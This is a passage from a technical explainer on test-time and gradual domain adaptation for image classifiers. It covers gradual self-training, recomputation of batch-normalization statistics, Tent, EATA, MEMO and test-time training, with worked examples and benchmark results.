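Now suppose unlabeled data are available after every 30 degrees. After the first turn, B is centered on (1.7, 1) and still lies entirely to the right of the axis, so every pseudo-label is correct. Retraining places the boundary midway between the discs, so it also turns by 30 degrees. The same happens at each later turn, and after four turns the classifier still labels every point correctly. The steps could be larger, but if a single turn exceeded about 75 degrees, part of each disc would cross the old boundary.

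Kumar and colleagues tested this on two image datasets. In the first, the labeled source has handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, the intermediate data cover 5 to 60 degrees, and the target covers 55 to 60. Each image appears at only one angle, so the model can't follow a single digit as it turns. The second dataset consists of yearbook portraits of American high school seniors, which the model classifies by gender. The source has 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935, the intermediate set has 14,000 from 1935 to 1969, and the target has 2,000 from 1969 to 1973.

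| Method | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target alone | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabeled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training step by step | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The last two methods use the same unlabeled images, so the large difference on digits comes from the order in which the model trains on them. At each step, the researchers dropped the 10% of images with the least confident predictions, but the results were similar without this filter.

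The intermediate images also have to lie between the two domains. In another test, Kumar and colleagues used only nearly upright digits and digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, and gradually raised the share of rotated ones. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as for direct self-training, because although the mixture changed slowly, each rotated digit still differed from the upright ones by about 55 degrees. For the road model, this suggests collecting images as fog thickens instead of gradually adding dense-fog images to clear ones.

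### Why regularization and hard labels matter

In the two-disc example, the old boundary still separates the pseudo-labels perfectly after the first turn, so fitting them does not require moving it. If the boundary stays vertical, it cuts both discs in half after three turns and misclassifies every point after four. Regularization, which limits the size of the weights, favors a boundary far from both classes and so makes the classifier follow the discs. Unlike in ordinary training, regularization is still needed here even with more data.

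Hard pseudo-labels matter for a similar reason. If the old model gives an input a 70% chance of belonging to class B and the training target is also 70%, the old weights already minimize the loss. Rounding the target up to 100% lets training lower the loss by changing the weights.

The experiments support this. The full method scored 83.8% on digits and 82.6% on portraits in this test, which used a different source model from the one in the table. Without regularization (here dropout and batch normalization), the scores fell to 45.8% and 76.5%. With soft labels, they were 44.1% and 80.1%. In a related digit test with 20,000 images per step, regularization still raised accuracy from 55.1% to 87.4%.

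### How errors grow along the way

Each step can add mistakes that the next one learns from. Kumar and colleagues proved a bound for regularized linear classifiers when the class proportions stay fixed. If L_0 is the initial loss on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss after T steps is at most

β^(T+1) · (L_0 + s), with β = 2/(1 − ρR).

Here ρ limits how far the points of a class move in one step, 1/R is the target margin between the classifier's boundary and the data, and s is a sampling error that shrinks as n, the number of images per step, grows. The points must move by less than the margin, so ρR is below 1 and β is at least 2. With an initial loss of 1% and no sampling error, the bound is at least 64% after five steps and is uninformative after six.

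Better analysis alone can't remove the exponential growth, because the researchers also construct a sequence of domains in which the loss doubles every two steps until it reaches 50%. Under stronger assumptions, errors need not build up. If each class is a round Gaussian cluster, the shifts are small, and unlabeled data are unlimited, a version of the method that starts near the best classifier finds the best one at every step.

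Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that grows linearly. Up to constants and logarithms, it is

L_0 + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

where Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between consecutive domains, a measure of how far one has to move the data to turn one domain into the next. The product TΔ is the length of the whole path. For a path of fixed length, extra steps make each jump smaller but add sampling error at every retraining. On digits, portraits and two other datasets, the error first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased, which supports the paper's prediction that there is a best number.

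The linear bound is far smaller than the exponential one when there are many steps, but it doesn't show that gradual self-training beats leaving the model unadapted. It rests on a lemma that a smooth classifier's loss changes by at most a constant times the distance between two domains. Applied directly to the source and target, the lemma bounds the unadapted model's loss by L_0 plus a constant times the distance between them, which is never more than the path length TΔ. The exponential bound does show a benefit in the two-disc example. No point moves more than 1.3 units per turn and the margin is 1.5, so with zero initial loss and unlimited data the bound guarantees zero loss, while the unadapted model misclassifies every point.

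### When the intermediate data are missing

Sometimes the intermediate data exist but their order is unknown. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* describes one solution, IDOL, which orders the data coarsely and then refines that order. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) notes that researchers can generate artificial intermediate domains when observed ones are sparse.

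*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) generates them along the shortest path, since a shorter path lowers the bound. Its method, GOAT, uses optimal transport to match points x_S in one domain with points x_T in the next, then places artificial points between them:

x_t = (1 − t/T) · x_S + (t/T) · x_T.

A point at 0 that is matched with a point at 3 moves to 1 and then 2 on the way. The method assumes that covariate shift holds in some feature space.

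Optimal transport takes the shortest path, which can lead to the wrong labels. After the discs turn 120 degrees, it matches A with B, so the artificial domains turn 60 degrees the wrong way. Self-training follows them smoothly to a classifier that is wrong about every point. Real data from the intermediate angles show which way the discs turned, but generated data can't.

The newest methods mainly improve how models use existing intermediate data. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowGDA, which trains a network to predict how features move from one domain to the next. FlowGDA pairs features z_l and z_r from neighboring domains and trains the network to output the displacement z_r − z_l at points along the line between them. It also moves labeled source features along the path and penalizes changes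 that would make the original classifier mislabel them.

FlowGDA scored 97.0% on rotating digits and 87.6% on portraits. In the same table, GOAT scored 86.4% and 83.6%, and ordinary gradual self-training scored 83.8% and 82.6%. The self-training scores match those in a regularization test by Kumar and colleagues, whose main experiment reached 87.9% and 83.8%, slightly above GOAT on both datasets. FlowGDA beat all of these results by a wider margin, particularly on digits, but it needs labeled source data during adaptation, so a company with only a trained model can't use it.

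## What does recomputing normalization statistics fix?

Recomputing normalization statistics corrects shifts that move or rescale a channel's values in much the same way in every image, as fog often does. It replaces the mean and variance stored in each batch-normalization layer with values computed from the new images. The learned weights stay the same, unlike in self-training, which changes them, usually over many passes through the data. Recomputation needs no labels, source data or gradients.

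### One channel in fog

In clear weather, a channel might have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. With a learned scale of 1 and a learned shift of 0, batch normalization turns the values 6, 10 and 14 into −1, 0 and 1. Most image networks then set negative values to zero, so about half of the channel's values reach the next layer.

Fog brightens a scene and lowers its contrast. Suppose it halves every value in this channel and adds 9. The three values become 12, 14 and 16, and the channel has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2. With the stored statistics, the network normalizes the three values to 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the values follow a bell curve, only about 2% of the normalized values are still negative, so the next layer receives a positive signal almost everywhere instead of a pattern of zeros and positive values.

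Normalizing with the mean and standard deviation of the foggy data turns the three values back into −1, 0 and 1. Recomputing the statistics likewise undoes any change of the form ax + b with a positive a. But it can't recover detail that the fog has hidden or fully undo a change that differs from image to image.

### From AdaBN to prediction-time normalization

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) introduced the method as Adaptive Batch Normalization (AdaBN) in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. They hypothesized that a network's weights store information about the labels, while its normalization statistics store information about the domain. To test the second part, they recorded the means and variances in one layer for batches of 64 images from two datasets with the same classes. A linear classifier given only those numbers identified which dataset a batch came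 from almost perfectly. This shows that the statistics contain information about the domain, but it doesn't rule out that they also contain information about the classes.

AdaBN computes the statistics over the whole target set before making predictions. On Office-31, a dataset of 31 kinds of office objects in three domains, it raised average accuracy from 75.5% to 76.7%. CORAL, which matches covariances, reached 76.3%, and the two methods together reached 77.2%.

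The gains on corrupted images were much larger. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on ImageNet-C in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. They measured mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results. Recomputing the statistics cut ResNet-50's score from 76.7% to 62.2% and raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 networks they tested from a standard software library improved. New statistics could not have helped so much if the corruptions had destroyed the features that these networks rely on, so many of those features apparently survive at the wrong scale.

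Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, pointed out that prediction services often already process inputs in batches for speed. Their version computes the statistics from the current batch, so nobody has to collect a target set first. It reached a mean corruption error of 60.3% with their ResNet-50. They also found that correcting only the last batch-normalization layer gave worse results than leaving all the stored statistics in place. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the errors have already compounded by the time they reach the last layer.

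### How many images does it take?

A small batch gives noisy statistics. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend the source statistics, μ_s and σ_s², with those of the n test images, μ_t and σ_t²:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t
σ² = N/(N + n) · σ_s² + n/(N + n) · σ_t².

The user chooses N, which acts like the number of imaginary source images added to the test batch. When N = 0, the blend uses only the test batch's statistics, and when N is very large, it is close to the stored statistics.

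Suppose N = 16 and the batch has 8 foggy images whose statistics are exactly right. The source statistics get a weight of two thirds, so the blended mean is 11.3 and the blended variance is 12. An average foggy value of 14 becomes 0.77, compared with 1 under the stored statistics and 0 under a full correction. With 512 images, the source statistics get a weight of only 3%, and the same value becomes 0.06.

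The best N balances two errors. In a simplified model that Schneider and colleagues analyze, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

(N²(μ_t − μ_s)² + nσ_t²) / (N + n)²,

where μ_t and σ_t² now stand for the true target statistics. The first term comes from keeping outdated statistics, and the second from sampling noise. The error is smallest at N = σ_t² / (μ_t − μ_s)², whatever the batch size. For the foggy channel this is only 0.25, but for a channel whose mean moved by a fifth of a standard deviation it is 25. One N has to serve every channel in the network, and the researchers recommend values from 8 to 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images.

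Their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C show how much the choice matters. The entries are mean corruption errors, and the unadapted model scores 76.7%.

| Images in the batch | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 71.6% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| 128 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 61.6% |
| 512 | 62.4% | 62.3% | 61.9% |

Estimating the statistics from a single image, with very little weight on the source statistics, makes the network worse than AlexNet. With more weight on the source statistics (N = 16), even one image helps, and 32 images give most of the gain. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) likewise reports that using 32 images raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%.

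### Results on CIFAR-10-C

Recomputation is still a useful baseline. In a 2026 comparison compiled by Maharana and colleagues, it cuts the average error on the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions from 43.5% to 20.4%. It halves the error for impulse noise and cuts it by 10.7 points for fog, but by only 0.9 points for brightness. These tests use batches of 200 images with the same corruption and a random mix of classes, which is close to ideal for recomputation.

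*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) covers all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Recomputing the statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average, with gains of 25.9 points for noise and 4.6 for weather. It reduced accuracy in seven mild combinations: the three lowest levels of brightness, the two lowest levels of fog, and the lowest level of both contrast change and defocus blur. The unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate on these, so there was little to correct.

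On a subset of six corruptions, accuracy was 68.5% without adaptation, 82.3% with batches of 32, 83.4% with batches of 128 and 83.6% with batches of 512. Gains beyond a hundred or so images were also small in the older ImageNet-C results.

### When the batch is unrepresentative

Recomputation removes any difference in mean and variance, including differences that come from the classes. In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt (2021) illustrate this with a feature centered at −2 for class A and 2 for class B. Its standard deviation within each class is 1. The classes are equally common in the source, so the overall mean is 0. The model predicts A for negative values and B for positive ones, and is wrong 2.3% of the time.

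If seven eighths of a test batch belongs to class A and nothing else has changed, the batch mean is −1.5, and restoring it to 0 adds 1.5 to every value. Class A is then centered at −0.5, so 31% of its members get the wrong label, and the overall error rises to 27%. If the whole batch belongs to class A, its center moves to 0 and half the predictions are wrong. Correcting the variance doesn't help, because rescaling values around 0 doesn't change their sign.

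On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell below 50% when Burns and Steinhardt recomputed the statistics on images of a single class. Accuracy stayed high when they kept the original statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 batch-normalization layers. Early layers respond mostly to edges and colors, which all classes share, while later layers respond to class-specific patterns. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test images so that every batch has a mix of classes. This works for a benchmark, but a car's vision system has to process images in the order they arrive, and neighboring frames show many of the same objects. NOTE and RoTTA are methods for such streams and are covered in a later section.

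Recomputation also works poorly when a shift affects only part of the image, because each channel has one mean for all positions. Burns and Steinhardt painted a black border over three quarters of every image. Recomputation lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. If the channel from the fog example outputs 0 wherever the image is black and is unchanged elsewhere, its mean falls to 2.5 and its standard deviation rises to about 4.8. Recomputation then turns an ordinary value of 10 in the visible part into 1.6, whereas the stored statistics would correctly turn it into 0.

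Mixing conditions within a batch weakens the method for a similar reason. If half of a batch is foggy and half is clear, the channel's mean is 12, which is too low for the foggy images and too high for the clear ones. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the ImageNet-C corruptions and severities together, recomputation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

### Natural shifts and large training sets

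The benefits are smaller when the images differ in ways other than corruption. The table shows accuracies for ResNet-50. The ImageNet-R and ObjectNet figures come from Schneider and colleagues, and the rest from Burns and Steinhardt.

| Test images | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 36.2% | 40.1% |
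| Stylized ImageNet (altered textures) | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints and backgrounds) | 21.8% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet (no shift) | 76.1% | 75.6% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, collected like the originals) | 63.2% | 60.9% |

Burns and Steinhardt conclude that recomputing normalization statistics helps substantially only when a shift changes local image statistics, such as texture and noise. An unusual viewpoint, such as an upside-down chair, changes the object's appearance in ways that rescaling channels cannot correct.

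The accuracy losses on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 occur because developers usually train on randomly cropped and altered images but test on unaltered ones, so the stored statistics describe slightly different images from those in the test. Burns and Steinhardt prevented the loss by recomputing the statistics on test images altered in the same way as the training images, then predicting on the unaltered test images. Nado and colleagues also saw accuracy on ImageNetV2 fall, from 62.0% to 58.3%, although the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 8.5 to 6.5 points.

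A user could compare the stored and recomputed statistics before deciding whether to switch. Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between them correlates with error on ImageNet-C. They fitted this relationship on one labeled corruption from each category and used it to predict the unadapted model's error on the others. The predictions were off by an average of 6 to 11 points, depending on the category, so a user can detect a large shift from the distance but can't rely on it in close cases.

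Training on far more data can remove the benefit of recomputation. Schneider and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 network on ImageNet-C. With training on ImageNet alone, recomputation cut the network's mean corruption error from 66.6% to 56.7%. After pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same network scored 51.7% without recomputation and 51.6% with it, and recomputation raised a larger version's error from 45.7% to 47.3%. A dataset that large probably includes many blurred and noisy images, which leaves less of a mismatch to correct.

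### Networks without batch normalization

Many transformers, including most vision transformers, use layer normalization instead of batch normalization. It computes a mean and variance across the features of a single input, both in training and in use, so there are no stored source statistics to replace. Such networks can still lose accuracy on corrupted inputs. Schneider and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-50 without batch normalization, with mean corruption errors of 72.0% and 72.4%. Both did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 with stored statistics (76.7%), but much worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 with recomputed statistics (62.2%).

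On the Cityscapes-to-ACDC driving benchmark, Maharana and colleagues list a mean intersection-over-union of 56.7% for the unadapted SegFormer-B5 and 55.3% after recomputation. The score fell in all four conditions, including from 69.2% to 68.5% in fog and from 40.3% to 38.2% at night. They attribute the drop to SegFormer's use of layer normalization, which makes methods based on batch statistics ineffective.

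That explains why the score didn't improve but not why it fell, because a network with no batch statistics would have scored the same. The standard SegFormer code has a batch-normalization layer near its output. Recomputing the statistics of that layer alone may have caused the drop, since Nado and colleagues also got worse results when they corrected only the last such layer.

### Predictions that depend on other inputs

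Recomputed statistics depend on the whole batch, so the same photograph can get different labels in different batches. In the example channel, a value of 14 becomes 0 among foggy images and 1 among clear ones. This dependence makes errors harder to reproduce and lets an attacker who shares a batch with other users affect their predictions, as a later section explains.

As a partial remedy, Nado and colleagues tested computing the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and keeping them fixed for all later batches. Performance dropped only slightly, and later predictions no longer depended on their own batch. In use, though, a person or program would have to detect when the weather has changed and the statistics need replacing.

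A running average avoids the need to detect changes and works with one image at a time, which suits a single camera:

μ ← (1 − λ)μ + λμ_t,

with the same rule for the variance. If λ is 0.05, the clear-weather statistics lose half their weight after about 14 frames, or roughly half a second of video. A smaller λ gives steadier statistics but takes longer to adjust when the car drives into fog.

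## Why would making a model more confident make it more accurate?

Making a model more confident can make it more accurate because its predictions all depend on the same parameters. A change that makes the model more confident in many correct predictions can also correct some uncertain ones, but if the mistakes outweigh the correct predictions, it can make correct ones wrong. Tent starts with the recomputed statistics described in the previous section, then adjusts the learned scale γ and shift β in each normalization layer to lower prediction entropy.

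### How Tent works

Wang and colleagues discard the stored statistics and freeze every weight except γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. Tent then repeats four steps:

1. Normalize every channel with the current batch's mean and variance, and predict a label for each image.
2. Average the entropy of these predictions over the batch.
3. Compute how this average changes with each γ and β, and move them a small step in the direction that lowers it.
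4. Use the new values for the next batch.

The extra cost is one backward pass per image, the computation that finds the gradients.

Restricting the update to γ and β is important. When Wang and colleagues let Tent change all the weights, it never beat the unadapted model. When they let it change only the last layer, accuracy improved and then declined. Tent also needs several images at a time, because it can bring the entropy of a single prediction to zero by giving all the probability to the class that is already most likely. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran Tent one image at a time on ImageNet-C photographs with heavy noise, and accuracy fell from 2.2% to 0.1%. With a sliding window of the last 64 images, accuracy rose to 29.5%.

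### What the gradient does

Take two classes, A and B, and a score z that gives class B the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The model predicts B when z is positive. The entropy is H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), so

dH/dp = log((1 − p)/p) = −z and dp/dz = p(1 − p),

which gives

dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p).

Lowering the entropy moves z against this gradient, so positive scores rise and negative scores fall, whether or not the predictions are correct. The gradient is largest at a confidence of about 82% and close to zero for predictions that are either undecided or almost certain. If Tent adjusted each score separately, no prediction would change.

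But γ and β affect every image. Suppose a positive score means class B and a negative score means class A. Three class A images each score −4, and three class B images score 2, 1 and −0.2, so the last one is misclassified. Now add a shift b to all six scores and update it to reduce entropy. Each image contributes z · p(1 − p) to the update, where z is its score and p is the sigmoid of z. This is −0.07 for each A image and 0.21, 0.20 and −0.05 for the B images. The total is 0.15, so b rises. With a step size of 1 and the entropies summed, two updates raise b by 0.31, which changes the misclassified image's score to 0.11 and corrects its prediction.

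The outcome depends on the other images. If the B scores were 1, −0.5 and −1, the total push would be −0.33. The updates would lower b until the one correctly classified B image was also misclassified.

In both cases the boundary between the classes moves away from the inputs near it. This helps if the classes form separate clusters, which self-training also assumes. Doubling every score would also lower the entropy without changing any prediction, so a fall in entropy alone doesn't show that the model has become more accurate.

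### Where Tent succeeds and fails

On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone and 47.4% for a network trained for robustness with adversarial noise and stylized images. When a network trained on house numbers was tested on MNIST digits, its error was 10.0% with Tent and 15.7% with recomputed statistics. On Cityscapes, a network trained on images from a computer game scored 28.8% without adaptation, 31.4% with recomputed statistics and 35.8% with Tent.

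The improvement extends to images that weren't used for the updates. When Wang and colleagues adapted the network on one set of corrupted images and tested it on another, it still improved.

In the harder direction, from MNIST to house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The network was wrong about most images at the start, so its mistakes probably outweighed its correct predictions, as in the second example above. A method that trained on both domains together, with self-supervised tasks, reached an error of 38.7%. Tent also did not help on ImageNetV2 or its CIFAR-10 counterpart, CIFAR-10.1.

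Even on favorable data, the settings matter a lot. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *AcTTA*, varied Tent's step size and batch size on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10-C. These are the resulting errors:

| Step size | Batches of 4 | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.5% | 94.4% | 51.6% |
| 0.001 | 87.8% | 40.1% | 35.3% |
| 0.0001 | 57.4% | 41.5% | 38.6% |

The step size that works best for large batches works very badly for batches of four. AcTTA keeps the entropy loss but adapts the network's activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, by changing their slopes and the point where they switch on. On CIFAR-10-C, adapting only these functions gave an error of 17.0%, compared with 18.5% for Tent, so adapting parameters other than γ and β can also work.

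### Is it because confident predictions are usually right?

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because predictions with lower entropy are more often correct. But this pattern comes from comparing different images under one model, and Tent changes the model, so the pattern doesn't show that lowering entropy improves accuracy. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, changes in entropy had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with changes in the loss on the true labels.

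Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested this explanation more directly. They ran Tent on ImageNet-C images with moderate noise, and accuracy on held-out images with the same noise rose by 12.4 points. When they ran Tent only on images that the model had initially misclassified, accuracy on the held-out images still rose by 10.5 points. It rose by 7.9 points even when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses.

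Most of the gain therefore doesn't require correct predictions. The two-class example can't explain this, because in that example a batch of mistakes only makes things worse. With 1,000 classes, a wrong prediction may still contain useful information. Noise probably distorts the features of many images in similar ways, so an update that makes the features of some images more distinct can help with the rest.

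### Entropy as the training loss without its labels

Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, searched for a better loss than entropy. They used a small neural network to turn the classifier's scores into a loss, and trained it on four labeled corruptions so that adapting with this loss would improve accuracy. The network could have learned almost any function of the scores. What it learned was very close to

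α · H(softmax(h / T)),

which is ordinary entropy computed on softened predictions. Here h is the list of class scores, softmax turns scores into probabilities, α is a constant and the temperature T makes the predictions less confident. On the 15 test corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the learned loss gave an error of 12.35%, this formula 12.32% and Tent 13.14%.

When the classifier was originally trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best adaptation loss changed to one that looked like a negative square. The best adaptation loss therefore seems to depend on how the classifier was trained.

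Goyal and colleagues explain this by writing the training loss as

L(h, y) = f(h) − yᵀh,

where y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For cross-entropy, f(h) = log Σ exp(h_i). A network flexible enough to fit every training example ends up near the minimum of L for each one, where the gradient is zero and so ∇f(h) = y. When the label is missing, ∇f(h) can take its place. This substitute is called the conjugate pseudo-label, and it gives the loss

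f(h) − ∇f(h)ᵀh.

For cross-entropy, ∇f(h) is the list of predicted probabilities, and the loss is exactly their entropy. The confident road pixel from the first section has the pseudo-label (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and a loss of 0.39. For squared error, f(h) = ½‖h‖², so the pseudo-label is h itself and the loss is −½‖h‖², the same negative square that the search found.

Earlier, soft pseudo-labels left the weights unchanged because the model's predictions already matched them. That holds only if the pseudo-labels stay fixed during the update. Here they change with the weights, and in the two-class case this change produces the whole gradient, −z · p(1 − p).

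The theory also improves results for networks trained with other losses. Goyal and colleagues trained networks with PolyLoss, which adds a term to cross-entropy. When they adapted a network from house numbers to MNIST, minimizing entropy cut the error from 28.3% to 14.3%, and minimizing the conjugate loss cut it to 10.7%. But the derivation assumes that the source weights are close to the best ones for the target, so it helps identify the right loss for a modest shift but doesn't explain why adaptation succeeds or fails under a large one.

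Temperature mattered as much as the choice of loss. On CIFAR-100-C, tuning it cut the error of entropy minimization from 41.2% to 36.1%. Entropy also beat two newer losses once all three had a tuned temperature, although both had looked better before. The tuning used labeled corrupted images, and a user with only unlabeled inputs would have to guess the temperature.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

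Press and colleagues tracked the features of test images over 50,000 updates. They grouped the features into clusters and measured how tight and well separated the clusters were. They also measured the distance from each cluster's center to the average features of clean images in the matching class.

Accuracy rose at first, then fell after a number of updates that varied with the dataset. The clusters became tighter in both phases in more than 98% of cases, but they stayed close to the clean class averages while accuracy was rising and drifted away while it was falling. Tighter clusters went with larger accuracy gains in the first phase (a correlation of 0.70), and more drift went with larger drops in accuracy in the second (a correlation of −0.79).

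The final layer stays frozen, and it learned to label features near the clean averages. Features that form tight clusters elsewhere can get confident but wrong labels, which entropy doesn't distinguish from confident, correct ones. These correlations don't prove that drift causes the decline, but they are consistent with this mechanism.

The theory also implies that if a model is already accurate on a dataset, its features should be well clustered, and minimizing entropy should change few of its predictions. Press and colleagues used this to estimate accuracy without labels. They counted how many of 1,000 predictions changed during adaptation, giving more weight to those in which the model had been confident. Over 23 datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 5.8 points, compared with 8.2 for the best earlier method. On one dataset of unusually difficult photographs, the error was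 21.6 points.

Even a model's final entropy is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an entropy-based method called DeYO five times on the same blurred images, changing only the random seed. Final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was only 34.6% accurate. They propose adapting several copies of the normalization parameters, pushing the copies apart and averaging their predictions. This improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points in difficult settings, but it requires maintaining several models.

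### Filtering images and limiting drift

EATA, the method of Niu and colleagues, makes three changes to Tent. First, it ignores images whose entropy is above a threshold E₀ = 0.4 log C, where C is the number of classes, and gives each remaining image a weight of

exp(E₀ − H).

With 1,000 classes, E₀ is 2.76. An image with an entropy of 1 gets a weight of 5.8, one with an entropy of 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with an entropy of 3 gets zero.

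EATA also ignores redundant images. It keeps a running average of the predictions it has learned from, and skips any image whose prediction is too similar to this average, as measured by the angle between the two lists of probabilities. Finally, it adds a penalty to the loss,

β_F Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²,

where θ_i⁰ is a parameter's original value, β_F sets the strength of the penalty, and ω_i measures how much the parameter matters for ordinary images. EATA estimates the ω_i once, from about 2,000 unlabeled images without corruption and the model's pseudo-labels for them. The penalty has little effect on accuracy for corrupted images. Its purpose is to preserve accuracy on ordinary ones, and the next section covers how this works on long streams.

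With the heaviest noise on ImageNet-C, the entropy filter cut Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7% and nearly halved the number of images that needed a backward pass. Adding the redundancy filter reduced that number further and brought the error to 65.0%. On one graphics card, EATA processed 50,000 images in 102 seconds, compared with 113 seconds for Tent.

These results seem to conflict with those of Press and colleagues. After they removed the correctly classified images, the rest had an average entropy of about 3.7, so EATA would have filtered out most of them, yet Tent still learned a great deal from them. The most likely explanation is that uncertain images help on average but add a lot of noise to the updates. On the same kind and level of image noise that Press and colleagues used, the entropy filter improved accuracy by only 2.3 points.

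Lowering entropy can also leave a model overconfident. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) extends EATA with a loss that raises the entropy of some predictions.

### Adapting to one image

*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) adapts the model to a single image, so it doesn't need a batch. It makes many altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its colors, and averages the model's predictions over the copies. It then changes all the weights by one step to lower the entropy of that average, and classifies the original image. It resets the weights to their source values before the next image.

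MEMO averages the model's predictions for the copies of an image, then computes the entropy of that average. Suppose the model assigns all its probability to "car" for one copy and to "bus" for another. Each prediction has an entropy of zero, so Tent's loss would be zero. The average prediction is half car and half bus, with an entropy of 0.69, and lowering that entropy makes the two predictions more consistent. In practice, averaging the copies' entropies instead works almost as well. On ImageNet-C, MEMO reduced a vision transformer's mean corruption error from 49.4% to 40.6%, while averaging the entropies reduced it to 41.2%.

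MEMO does best when the images in a batch share no common corruption. On ImageNet-A, a set of unrelated natural photographs that are hard to classify, MEMO cut the same transformer's error from 73.9% to 69.8%, while Tent raised it to 82.1%. Averaging the predictions over altered copies of each image, without changing any weights, did slightly better than MEMO, with an error of 68.9%. But for a network pretrained on billions of Instagram images, MEMO cut the error from 54.9% to 43.2%, while averaging cut it only to 49.1%.

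MEMO's main drawback is speed. With 64 copies of each image, it took almost a second per image, too slow for a moving car. With four copies, it took about a tenth of a second and kept much of the benefit. MEMO also has to reset the model after every image, because in early trials without resets the model tended to give every image the same label with complete confidence.

Test-time prompt tuning applies a similar idea to vision-language models such as CLIP. In a caption like "a photo of a dog", it replaces the words before the class name with adjustable vectors, and works as follows:

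1. Crop the picture in many random ways and compare each crop with every caption.
2. Keep only the crops with the most confident predictions, since others may have missed the object.
3. Average their predictions and adjust the vectors to lower the entropy of the average.
4. Classify the picture with the new captions, then restore the original vectors.

CLIP's own weights never change, so no mistake carries over to the next picture. But if CLIP confidently predicts the wrong object in most crops, tuning will strengthen the mistake.

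### A self-supervised task instead of confidence

Test-time training adapts a model using a self-supervised task rather than the model's own answers. The network learns this task alongside the main one and keeps training on it during use. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the task is rotation prediction.

An update with step size α changes the main loss by approximately

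−α ∇L_main · ∇L_rotation.

Training on rotation prediction at test time helps only if its gradient points in broadly the same direction as the main task's gradient. Joint training encourages this on source images but can't guarantee it on new ones. The rotation task must also suit the new domain. A satellite photograph, for example, has no natural upright position, and a date stamp in the corner of an image would let the network predict the rotation without recognizing any objects.

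The table compares these methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The errors are averages over the 15 corruptions, calculated from the results of Niu and colleagues.

| Method | Error | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 82.0% | 0 |
| Recomputed statistics | 66.5% | 0 |
| Tent, reset after every batch | 69.4% | 1 |
| Tent | 57.4% | 1 |
| EATA | 52.2% | 0.5 |
| MEMO | 76.1% | 64 |
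| Test-time training | 62.4% | 20 |

Test-time training used a differently trained network without batch normalization, whose unadapted error was 82.6%. It helped greatly with noise but slightly raised the error for glass blur, from 91.7% to 92.2%. MEMO's score looks poor partly because it adapts to one image at a time, while Tent and EATA learn from thousands of images with the same corruption. Tent depends on this accumulation. When it restarted with every batch, it did worse than recomputed statistics alone.

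### Adapting without backpropagation

Xiao and Snoek note that repeated model updates make test-time adaptation require a lot of computation. Some methods avoid gradients. T3A freezes the network and adjusts only a stored example, or prototype, of each class's features, while LinearTCA, covered earlier, transforms the features with a single matrix.

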